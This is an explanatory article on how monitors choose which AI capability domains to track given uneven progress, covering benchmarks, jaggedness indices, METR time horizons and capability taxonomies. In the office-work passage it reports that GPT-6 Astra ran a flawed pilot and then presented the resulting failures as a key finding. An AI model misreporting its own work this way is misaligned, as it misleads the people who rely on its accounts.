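# Choosing which AI capability domains to monitor when progress is uneven

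## Indicators, domains and uneven progress

An artificial intelligence (AI) capability indicator is a measurement repeated over time to track what AI systems can do or what effects they have. Nobody can measure everything, so the people who run indicators divide AI's abilities into domains, which are groups of tasks tracked together, such as coding, persuasion or object manipulation. They then monitor only some of these domains. Their choice matters because AI improves faster in some domains than in others.

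Suppose a monitor (the person or body that runs a set of indicators) has money for eight domains. It chose them two years ago on the best guesses of the time, since nobody knew where AI would advance fastest, and built good tests for each. AI is also advancing in dozens of other domains. If this year's biggest jump comes in one of those, the monitor's charts won't show it, even if all eight are accurate.

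AI capabilities can improve quickly. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best AI models took six months to go from struggling with Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, to winning more than 90% of runs at its base difficulty. Performance in a video game matters little in itself, but a change that fast could begin and end between reviews if a monitor reviews its list of domains only once a year.

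### What indicators are and who runs them

Most indicators start from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare AI systems. A benchmark becomes an indicator when people run it on successive generations of systems and plot the scores. Some indicators don't use tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built its Economic Index by matching millions of conversations between Claude and its users to work tasks in O*NET, a US government database of occupations.

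Benchmarks saturate over time, meaning that scores get so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates one system from another. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model of that name, gives the model's score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, as 98%. A later model could be far better at mathematics and gain at most two points there. A monitor with eight domains therefore has to spend some of each year's money replacing saturated tests in those domains, and can't spend that money on adding a ninth.

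Several kinds of organisation monitor AI capabilities. Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Stanford University publishes a yearly AI Index, and the UK government's AI Security Institute published a report on frontier AI trends in December 2025. The big laboratories monitor their own models. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI focus on sudden strength in a few critical areas, such as cyber capabilities and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

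The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has tried to cover the whole field with its AI Capability Indicators, a set of nine scales. Three cover seeing and acting in the physical world (vision, manipulation and robotic intelligence). The other six cover language; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; critical thinking and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking); and knowledge, learning and memory. Each scale has five levels, running from problems that AI has already solved up to performance that reproduces every aspect of the human ability. AI's rating is the highest level at which it performs robustly and reliably. Experts draw on formal tests where these exist, but rely on their own judgement for most of social interaction and creativity, where few such tests exist.

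Careful indicators also take a long time to develop. The OECD's took five years, ending with a peer review in late 2024, so the work began before ChatGPT came out in 2022. The first published ratings, which describe the state of the art in November 2024, place AI at level 2 or 3 on all nine scales. The OECD explains that the ratings are similar partly because of how its experts built the scales, with what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what remained at the upper ones. The ratings are therefore little help in judging whether AI was further along in language than in handling objects.

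People who base decisions on a set of AI capability indicators are trusting it to cover the domain that matters to them. Education ministries have to judge which abilities students will still need. Labour ministries want to know which occupations AI might affect first, and the OECD has mapped its nine scales to occupational requirements for them, looking 5 to 10 years ahead. The European Union's AI Act requires regular monitoring of AI capabilities. Morris and colleagues argue that an unexpected leap in automated discovery of software flaws could endanger power grids or banks before their defenders had time to prepare.

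### Jagged progress

People noticed that AI capabilities were uneven long before language models existed. Moravec (1988) observed in *Mind Children* that machines could be superhuman at some tasks while struggling with others that seem basic, and that high-level reasoning took relatively little computation compared with low-level perception. This observation is now called Moravec's paradox. For example, computers played good checkers decades before any robot could cross a cluttered room as well as a toddler. This complicates the choice of domains to monitor, because the obvious way to guess what AI will manage next is to ask what people find easy, and that can mislead.

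The word "jagged" came later, in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues. It reported a field experiment on how AI affected knowledge workers' output. According to a Harvard retrospective (2026), there was little rigorous field evidence at the time about where AI helped professionals and where it hurt them. The frontier in the title is an imaginary line around the tasks that AI can do. It is jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. The phrase caught on well before the journal *Organization Science* published the study in March 2026, and it popularised the idea among people who had never heard of Moravec.

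Jagged progress, then, is progress that is much faster or further along in some domains than in others, judged against a human baseline. The baseline is part of the definition. Humans are uneven too, and no single person is good at everything, so Morris and colleagues compare AI with groups of people and count a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern. (They also propose a numerical index of jaggedness.)

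Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra topped the Epoch Capabilities Index with 166 points, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index. On the software engineering version, Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 167 to 164. Anyone who chose a model for programming from the overall ranking alone would have picked the lower-scoring model.

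The contrast is starker in ordinary office work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly and graded the results as they would grade an employee's. Astra and Fable 5.1 each met 65% of the requirements on average. Astra had nearly exhausted FrontierMath's Tier 4, but when it had to run a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token budget (roughly, the amount of text a model may produce) so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither of these newer models, which were at the top of Epoch's index, met the employee standard.

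Some gaps close without much notice. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their evaluation because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart in one try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The remaining gaps may be getting harder to describe. Mollick, who co-wrote the 2023 study, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that jaggedness no longer shows up as simple errors. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to rebuild a famously demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The research was sound, but the first version was accurate and joyless, the second was a children's game, and the model didn't notice either problem itself. This is one user's impression, and Mollick isn't sure whether the model's taste or the instructions were at fault, but it is hard to see which existing benchmark would have detected these problems.

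Morris and colleagues expect progress to remain uneven, but they allow that a sufficiently advanced system could teach itself whatever capabilities it lacked, which would make the choice of domains much less important. Nothing in the 2026 results suggests that any system has done this yet.

### The vocabulary of sampling

Choosing which domains to watch is a sampling problem, and survey statisticians have terms for its parts. Suppose a town council wants to know how rents are changing. The population is every rented home in the town. The council can't visit them all and has no complete list of them, but it does have a register of landlords. That register is its sampling frame, the list from which it will choose. Sublet rooms and informal lets are not on the register, so the survey will miss them however carefully the council chooses from it.

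The council could draw a random sample, in which every home on the register has a known probability of selection. It could also sort the register by neighbourhood first and draw twenty homes from each, so that no neighbourhood is left out by chance. Each neighbourhood is then a stratum, a group within the frame from which the council draws a set number of homes. Or an official could pick homes by hand for a particular reason, such as being near a new railway station where rents seem likely to rise. Statisticians call this a purposive sample.

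In AI monitoring, the population is everything AI systems might do that somebody would want to know about, and the frame is the list of domains that the monitor considers. A stratum might be "physical tasks" or "scientific research". The monitor is worse off than the council because no register of AI capabilities exists. It has to write its own frame, and the capability most likely to be missing is one that nobody thought of. Each domain is also sampled, since a score for "biology" depends on which biology tasks the test-makers happened to include.

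GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, uses a purposive sample of domains. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) defend this approach and criticise other broad benchmarks for selecting domains by their share of the economy or by the O*NET classification. They expect AI's impact to be very uneven, so they chose 11 domains where they think frontier models will matter most: chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, legal work, quantitative trading, recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI), hardware design, materials science, alignment and software engineering. They deliberately left out government and real estate. This may well be a good choice, but GDPx has no tasks that would show a sudden improvement in AI's ability to run a planning department, for example.

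The GDPx list shares no domain names with the OECD's nine scales, partly because GDPx mainly lists professional fields while the OECD mainly lists human abilities. A large improvement in "problem solving" might therefore show up in several GDPx domains at once. The OECD's manipulation and robotic intelligence scales, however, have no obvious equivalent on the GDPx list.

### The average pace and the domain that runs ahead

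A city council might want to know the average rise in rents, perhaps to set a housing allowance. Or it might want early warning of the one street where rents are about to double, so that it can help the tenants there. A random sample of a few hundred homes works well for estimating the average but badly for early warning, because it may not include any homes on that street.

A hypothetical example shows how a sample of AI domains can give a good estimate of the general pace of progress but fail as a warning. If 39 of 40 domains improve by 10 points in a year and one improves by 50, the true average is 11. A monitor that draws eight domains at random has an 80% chance of missing the fast one. It would then report an average of 10, which is close to the true figure but gives no sign of the one development that everybody would have wanted to hear about. If the sample does include the fast domain,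 its average is 15, which is a worse estimate of the general pace even though the monitor has detected the large improvement.

Someone who wants to measure average progress should choose domains impartially and keep the list stable, so that figures can be compared from year to year. It helps if domains tend to progress together. According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), benchmark scores are highly correlated even across nominally different domains, which allows Epoch to combine them into one index and use its trend to detect whether progress has sped up.

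Catching a domain that advances much faster than the others requires watching many domains and being willing to change the list. Rough measurements of many domains may be more useful than exact measurements of a few, but some rough scores will jump by chance, so a monitor needs a better test in reserve to check them. It also makes sense to look hardest where one expects progress. Epoch AI does this alongside its index. It concedes that nobody can predict exactly which capability will bring the next surge in use, but it names several likely candidates: cybersecurity, fast and reliable computer use, and talking a less-skilled technician through repairing a machine on a factory floor.

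Morris and colleagues warn that people who track only the general floor of AI ability, meaning the level it reaches across all domains, could be surprised by spikes above it. They also argue that a rising floor makes dangerous spikes more likely, because a task such as planning a biological attack requires reasoning, coding and subject knowledge together. If they are right, monitors can use a measure of general progress to decide when to search harder for spikes, but not where. However, their paper is theoretical, its worked example covers only two benchmarks, and it leaves the link between uneven ability and real-world risk to future research. For now, the laboratories mostly choose where to look by using a threat model, which sets out a path from an AI capability to a particular harm, and they monitor the capabilities along that path.

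## Measuring how uneven AI progress is

A mathematics score can't be compared directly with a score on visual puzzles, so a researcher who wants to measure how uneven AI progress is must first put the results on a common scale. Morris and colleagues compare each score with the spread of human scores on the same test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead uses the time the tasks take people. With either scale, the result depends heavily on which domains the researcher includes.

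### The jaggedness profile and index

Morris and colleagues start by turning each raw score into a z-score, which says how many standard deviations the model is above or below the human average. (The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around their average.) If x is the model's score on a test, μ the human average and σ the human standard deviation, then:

z = (x − μ) / σ

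The next step is to clip extreme z-scores, because one vastly superhuman result could otherwise outweigh all the others. If the chosen limit C is 3, for example, any z-score above 3 counts as 3 and any below −3 counts as −3. Morris and colleagues concede that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human percentile. A C of 3.1 would match the 99.9th percentile. The clipped scores, one for each domain, form the model's jaggedness profile.

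Finally, the jaggedness index J reduces the profile to one number, the standard deviation of the clipped scores:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

Here N is the number of domains, zᵢ is the clipped score in domain i and z̄ is the average of those scores. A model with the same score in every domain has a J of 0, however far that score is above or below the human average.

The paper's worked example uses two Google models and two tests. On AIME 2025, a 15-question mathematics competition, the human average is 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, a z-score of 1.99, which would put it in roughly the top 3% of an expert group. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, people average 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. The model scored 41%, a z-score of −1.02, or roughly the bottom 16%. With only two domains, J is half the distance between the two z-scores, about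 1.50. The later Gemini 3 Pro improved a little in mathematics and a lot on the puzzles, so J fell to 0.91, meaning that Gemini became less uneven by this measure.

### How one more domain reverses the result

Both models could be so far below people in a third domain, such as a manual skill, that they are at the lower limit of −3. Adding that domain would reverse the trend, even though neither model has changed.

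| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (z-score) | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| Visual reasoning (z-score) | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| J with these two domains | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| Hypothetical third domain (z-score) | −3 | −3 |
| J with all three domains | 2.05 | 2.19 |

Gemini 3 Pro looks more even across two domains because its weaker score caught up with its stronger one. Adding a third domain, where its score stayed the same, makes the model look more uneven because the other two scores moved further away from it. Both results are correct, since whether AI is getting more uneven depends on which domains are compared.

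The tests' maximum scores also affect J. A perfect 15 on AIME is a z-score of only 2.50, and a perfect ARC-AGI-1 score is 1.57. A model with full marks on both would therefore have a J of about 0.47, purely because the maximum z-scores differ.

J can also stay the same while a model's abilities change a lot. Suppose its z-scores are 1 in one domain and −1 in another, and a year later they are 1 and 3. In the second domain, the model has gone from below average to above nearly everyone, yet J is 1 in both years. Morris and colleagues suggest that a large change in J may be an early sign of safety problems. They may be right, but a small change doesn't rule such problems out. A monitor is better off looking at the profile, where a jump like this is obvious, and treating J as a summary that only makes sense for a fixed list of domains.

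### METR's time horizons

METR's scale uses a unit that is easy to understand, human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to 12 AI models released since 2019. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon has even odds of completing a task that would take a person two hours, though the model may finish much sooner.

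To find the horizon, METR fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. In the notation of METR (2026), the curve amounts to:

chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the task's human working time, h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. The horizon is shorter for success rates above 50%. Epoch AI pointed out in 2025 that the best model's horizon was about an hour at 50% reliability but around 15 minutes at 80%.

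Kwa, West and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months. Their tasks were all software or research, so in July 2025 METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* examined whether other domains followed the same trend. METR took nine existing benchmarks with public scores for many models, estimated how long their tasks would take people, and used those times and scores to estimate the horizons. It ran almost no new tests. The nine benchmarks covered fewer than nine domains, since several tested programming or mathematics.

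| Domain and benchmark | Source of the human times | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and research (METR's own tasks) | Mostly timed attempts by people | About 100 minutes | About 4 months |
| Mathematics contests (Mock AIME) | Estimated time per exam question | In the range of 50 to 200+ minutes | About 3 months |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Experts' time annotations | In the same range | 2 to 6 months |
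| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) | One researcher's typical times on practice problems | In the same range | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use (OSWorld, WebArena) | Recorded human demonstrations | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar to software |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Distance between driver interventions, converted to minutes | Found by a different method | About 20 months |

The table shows that domains differ in both level and rate of improvement. Computer use had a much shorter horizon than software in 2025, but that horizon was growing about as fast, so METR described computer use as roughly two years behind. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain part of the gap, since they were involved in more than 75% of a sample of 550 failures on OSWorld. Self-driving was improving much more slowly than the other domains, though METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

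These figures are rough, as METR acknowledges. The Tesla data came from a website that combines surveys with tracking apps, and METR had no data for Waymo, a rival it thought was probably far ahead. METR also had hardly any domains with short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether weak domains usually catch up or stagnate. Its data mostly left out management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

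In some domains the scale didn't work. METR tried using video length to measure the difficulty of questions about a video, but Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 67.4% correctly on videos of 30 to 60 minutes, against 81.7% on videos under two minutes. A horizon means little if length barely affects success, so METR left video out of its main comparison. A comparison like this will leave out any domain where long tasks aren't harder than short ones, however fast AI is improving there.

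### Measurements since 2025

The levels in METR's 2025 comparison are now out of date. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page last updated in May 2026, still referred readers to that comparison for other domains. By then METR was having difficulty measuring AI capability even in its main domain.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of software tasks, but within weeks METR (2026) reported that this set, too, was nearly saturated. Saturation made the estimates much less precise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

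METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that leading models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did much worse on tasks that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

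AI performance is also very uneven within what most monitors would count as one domain. METR's page gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looked at how coding agents perform in the company's own research. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents managed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. A monitor that tracked "AI research" as a single domain would have averaged these results together.

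The gap between benchmarks and real work can be as large as the gap between domains. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80% reliability and found that benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. In 2025, METR found a gap of similar size between software and computer use. Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the exact ratios are less reliable than their general size.

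### Level and speed

AI progress can be uneven in level, meaning that AI is further along in some domains than in others at a given date, or in speed, meaning that it is improving faster in some domains than in others. J measures unevenness of level. Anyone monitoring AI for early warning also needs to measure unevenness of speed, because a domain where AI is far behind can still be the next to cause trouble.

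Suppose, using hypothetical numbers like METR's, that AI has a time horizon of 2 minutes in domain A, doubling every 4 months, and 100 minutes in domain B, doubling every 20 months. If the risk becomes serious at 8 hours in both domains, AI reaches that level in A after about 7.9 doublings, or 32 months, and in B after about 2.3 doublings, or 45 months. The risk becomes serious more than a year earlier in A, although the horizon there started 50 times shorter. Someone who ranked the domains by their current horizons would have been monitoring B.

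The useful quantity is the time left before a domain reaches a threshold, which depends on both its current level and its speed. A domain that doubles every three months may be years away from mattering or already past the point of concern. Projections of the time left also assume constant speed, but speeds don't always stay constant. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. It had only about a year of earlier data for WeirdML, so it could have missed a speed-up there.

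The speed of AI progress can be easier to measure than the level of capability. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's software results while allowing for errors in the times humans took on the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error affects the horizons more because doubling every task's human time doubles every horizon but leaves the growth rate the same.

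The effect of task choice is harder to avoid. When METR moved to its larger task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, even though most of the models and many of the tasks stayed the same. If partly changing a set of software tasks can shift the estimate that much, small differences in speed between whole domains probably mean very little, though a difference as large as the one between 4 months and 20 is more meaningful.

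A deeper objection is that equal steps on these scales may not be equal amounts of progress. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that measuring speed requires a scale on which each unit means the same improvement, as with degrees Celsius, and that AI capability has no such scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in METR's software data, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty climbs steadily above 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If computer-use tasks have a similar range where difficulty barely rises, a horizon of a minute or two could increase sharply without much underlying improvement.

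Lewis's argument is a good reason to distrust statements such as "AI is improving twice as fast in biology as in law". It matters less for early warning, which can rely on comparisons within one domain. A monitor can check whether AI is improving faster than before on the same test, and whether it will soon pass a level that gives reason for concern. This takes several measurements over time, so the first test of a domain added after a surprise shows how capable AI is but not how fast it is improving. Running older models on the new test can fill in the missing history, as Kwa, West and colleagues did with models going back to 2019.

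### What a human baseline hides

Both scales depend on which humans AI is compared with. In the Gemini example, the models are compared with experts in mathematics and with average people in visual reasoning. If the mathematics baseline were ordinary adults instead, both models would probably reach the upper limit of 3 in mathematics, and J would rise from 1.5 and 0.9 to about 2.0 and 1.3. METR's human times come mostly from skilled contractors who were new to the project, and METR thinks these times probably overstate how long an expert would need. The times also don't measure how fast AI works. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete.

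The bigger problem is abilities that people lack. If no human can do a task, everyone scores zero, so the standard deviation is zero and the z-score is undefined. The time horizon fails as well, because there are no human completion times to measure. Morris and colleagues recognise the problem. Clipping keeps infinite values out of the index, but it also gives every ability beyond the limit the same score. A domain in which AI went from slightly superhuman to a thousand times better would appear as a flat line at 3.

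Time horizons can give odd results for chess. Epoch AI describes a speculative calculation in which chess programs had horizons of hours or days by the early 1990s and would have horizons of decades today. Nobody can check the current figure because nobody has spent decades on a chess move. In the same article, Epoch AI notes that AI could already find information quickly in texts that would take most people days to read. For abilities like that, a monitor can drop the human comparison and track the raw quantity, such as how long a text a model can search before it starts missing things. The result won't fit into a jaggedness profile, but a sudden change will still be visible.

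## Ways of dividing AI capability into domains

In 2025, language models still kept almost nothing of what they learned after their training ended. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats the ability to retain new learning as a separate domain, in which both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero. The OECD combines this ability with knowledge and memory in a single scale, and rated AI at level 3 out of 5. Someone monitoring only the OECD's combined rating could therefore miss one of AI's biggest weaknesses, which a separate score makes visible.

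Monitors choose what to test from a list of capability domains, so they may miss progress in any domain the list leaves out. Most lists in use come from either research on human abilities or descriptions of jobs.

### What a good list needs

An ideal list of domains would cover every ability, including new ones. Its domains would overlap very little, so that one improvement is not mistaken for several. The list would stay the same from year to year. Each domain would be measurable, meaning that test-makers could write tasks for it and agree on what counts as success.

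Finally, a monitor should be able to split a domain when one part of it speeds up, which requires keeping the results of every task and not only the overall score. Suppose "coding" has five equally weighted parts, and in one year AI improves by 50 points at finding software flaws and by 5 points at each of the others. The coding score rises by 14 points, which looks like broad improvement. With the task results, the monitor can separate out flaw-finding and plot its history.

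These properties conflict. Splitting a domain makes the list less stable, and the easiest way to make a list exhaustive is to add vague headings that nobody knows how to test. A hierarchy helps with stability because the monitor can keep the broad domains fixed and change only the subdomains.

### Lists of human abilities

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lists ten "cognitive faculties" based on research in psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people across the full range of mental abilities.) Eight of the faculties are building blocks: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Generation covers producing text, speech, movements and computer actions, and executive functions include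 planning and resisting habitual responses. The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the building blocks, so some overlap is deliberate.

To rate a system, evaluators would give it private tasks aimed at each faculty, then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The system's result on each faculty is the percentage of those people it outperforms. Once the system outperforms everyone in the sample, this percentage can't rise any further, even if the system improves.

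So far this is mostly a plan, and the paper's example profiles are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests for four of the ten faculties (metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition). Some of these matter a great deal for early warning, such as social cognition, which covers deception and persuasion. Many of the good benchmarks that do exist are public, so models may have seen the answers in training. DeepMind is working with academics on new private tests.

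Burnell and colleagues deliberately left response speed, creativity and behavioural tendencies such as risk-taking off the list. Response speed depends partly on hardware, and they think creativity may be hard to separate from intelligent behaviour in general. They leave behavioural tendencies to other evaluations.

*A Definition of AGI* also has ten domains, but they all come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. They used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each domain counts for 10% of a model's total score, and 100% means matching a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues specify the kinds of task in each domain rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can assess a model by hand.

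| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

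The totals depend on how the theory divides up the mind. Three of the ten domains are kinds of memory, and GPT-5 did badly in all three. Merging them into one domain and weighting the resulting eight equally would raise GPT-5's total to about 65%, but GPT-4's only to 29%. The gap between the two models would widen from 30 points to 36 without any change in their answers.

The mathematics domain is also limited because it covers only what an educated adult might know, from arithmetic to calculus. GPT-5 already had full marks in 2025, so GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would not raise the mathematics score. Hendrycks and colleagues also excluded physical abilities, such as motor skills and touch, and economically valuable specialist know-how. Those exclusions are reasonable in a definition of human-level thinking, but anyone who used the list to decide what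 to monitor would leave out the same abilities.

The OECD's nine scales include physical abilities, unlike the domains in *A Definition of AGI*. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* gives two reasons why its 30 core experts started from abilities rather than work tasks. There are thousands or tens of thousands of distinct tasks, too many for policymakers to follow, and most tasks need several abilities, which AI may affect in different ways.

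The evidence behind the ratings varies a lot. For vision, the experts examined 120 computer-vision applications from a database of more than 600. For manipulation, they found 11 benchmark tasks, but none that fully covered the top two levels. They rated knowledge, learning and memory mainly by inferring from AI systems' design what they could store and learn. The OECD also drafted a tenth scale, for consciousness, but left it out of the first release.

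Each rating describes the best AI of any kind, so the nine ratings together don't describe any one system. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* notes that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, led on creativity in the 2024 ratings. Symbolic AI, which follows explicit logical rules, led on problem solving at level 2, while language models were at level 1. Language models could therefore have risen to level 2 in problem solving without changing the published rating.

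The scales also overlap. Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state false information as fact. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* places the abilities that would fix this at level 5 on two scales but at level 3 on the metacognition scale. The OECD acknowledges that it may need to reconcile them. Until it does, the same breakthrough could count as a small step on one scale and as reaching the top level on another.

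### Lists of job skills

Governments already keep long lists of what people do at work. The biggest are O*NET, the US database that Anthropic used for its Economic Index, and ESCO, the European classification of skills, competences, qualifications and occupations. O*NET describes about 900 occupations, and the *Global Automation Atlas* counts 18,797 standardised tasks across them. Job analysts supplied O*NET's original data. Surveys of workers and occupation experts now update it, with new versions every year, according to *Data Sources and Limitations for Occupational Skills*.

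O*NET divides work in several ways. Its list of abilities looks much like a psychologist's, with entries such as deductive reasoning and oral comprehension. Its list of skills is closer to everyday work and includes persuasion, negotiation, programming, troubleshooting and repairing. Both lists appear in an appendix to the National Research Council's *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010).

Lists of occupations don't include ratings of AI, so someone has to add them. Dorsey and Oppler, of the Human Resources Research Organization, proposed sampling occupations from such a list and asking experts what AI could do in each. In Kalamova's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests*, experts rated AI on 13 tasks from certification and licensing tests in six occupations. Real tasks were more concrete to judge than an abstract skill like literacy, but they were so complex that reliable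 judgements were hard to collect.

The OECD instead asks what level of each of its nine abilities a job needs. *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* gives a tentative example from teaching, in which adapting lessons to students' needs takes level 5 in both language and social interaction and level 4 in problem solving, all well above AI's 2024 ratings. In 2026, the OECD turned such comparisons into an index of the gap between AI's abilities and each occupation's requirements. The gaps were smallest in routine information processing and administrative work. The index is useful for labour policy, but it adds no new evidence about AI, so it will miss any advance that the nine scales miss.

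Job lists cover only paid work, so they leave out much of what people do elsewhere, such as keeping a friend company or running a scam. They also take basic abilities for granted. An earlier review, the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, points out that many skill lists omit abilities shared by nearly all healthy adults, such as finding one's way through a cluttered place. Employers have no reason to ask for these abilities, but an AI system may lack them.

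### A taxonomy for language models

In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) adapted categories of human cognition to language models. They started from textbooks on cognition, and ten research assistants refined the categories by searching 50 years of literature. The taxonomy has 14 domains and 91 subskills, arranged in three layers. The bottom layer contains perception, attention and memory. The middle layer includes reasoning and two kinds of language ability, and the top layer contains abilities that draw on the others, such as planning and moral reasoning. The subskills make this taxonomy easier to split into smaller domains than the OECD's nine scales.

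Fang and colleagues used the taxonomy to see what researchers study, and did not rate any AI systems. They screened 31,505 papers from four large AI conferences between 2023 and 2025 and kept the 15,934 that focused on language models. Three AI models labelled each paper, and a fourth settled cases where they disagreed too much. Of the papers kept, 22.3% directly studied understanding and producing meaning in language, and 21.3% directly studied reasoning. Six domains each accounted for less than 2%: social reasoning, emotion, theory of mind (working out what others think and want), creativity (75 papers), cultural competence and moral reasoning.

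Coverage was also narrow within domains. Of the 722 papers that directly studied attention, 717 dealt with selective attention, the ability to ignore distractions, but only 65 dealt with noticing and turning towards something new. A monitor could count attention as covered because benchmarks for it exist, yet have almost no data on how well AI systems notice and turn towards something new.

These figures measure research interest at AI conferences, so they miss work published in security or psychology journals. Fewer researchers are likely to notice if AI progress speeds up in a neglected domain, but neglect doesn't necessarily mean that progress there is slow.

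The domains overlap substantially. More than half of the papers that directly studied reasoning also directly studied meaning in language. Fang and colleagues did not intend the domains to be mutually exclusive. Overlap is fine for labelling papers, but a monitor that averaged scores across the domains would count some improvements twice.

### Persuasion, software flaws and a broken machine

Three abilities that a monitor might want to follow show how much the choice of list matters.

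| List | Persuasion | Finding software flaws | Repairing a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, ten faculties | Named under social cognition | Split among four faculties | Motor control and tool use, under generation |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, ten domains | Not listed | Not listed | Physical side excluded |
| OECD, nine scales | Mentioned on two scales | Related skills on two scales | Assembly mentioned, but not repair |
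| O*NET skills | Named | Programming and troubleshooting | Named |
| Fang and colleagues, 14 domains | Not listed | Not listed | Physical side excluded |

The OECD scales include persuasion under both creativity and problem solving, with conflicting implications for whether AI can do it. Successfully arguing a point in a political debate is an example of level 3 creativity, which the OECD says AI had reached by November 2024. Excelling at persuasive tasks belongs to level 5 of problem solving, where AI was at level 2. Someone who wanted to know before an election whether AI was getting more persuasive couldn't find out from either scale. Burnell and colleagues do better by listing persuasion by name and noting that it could be harmful, but it belongs to one of the four faculties that lack good tests.

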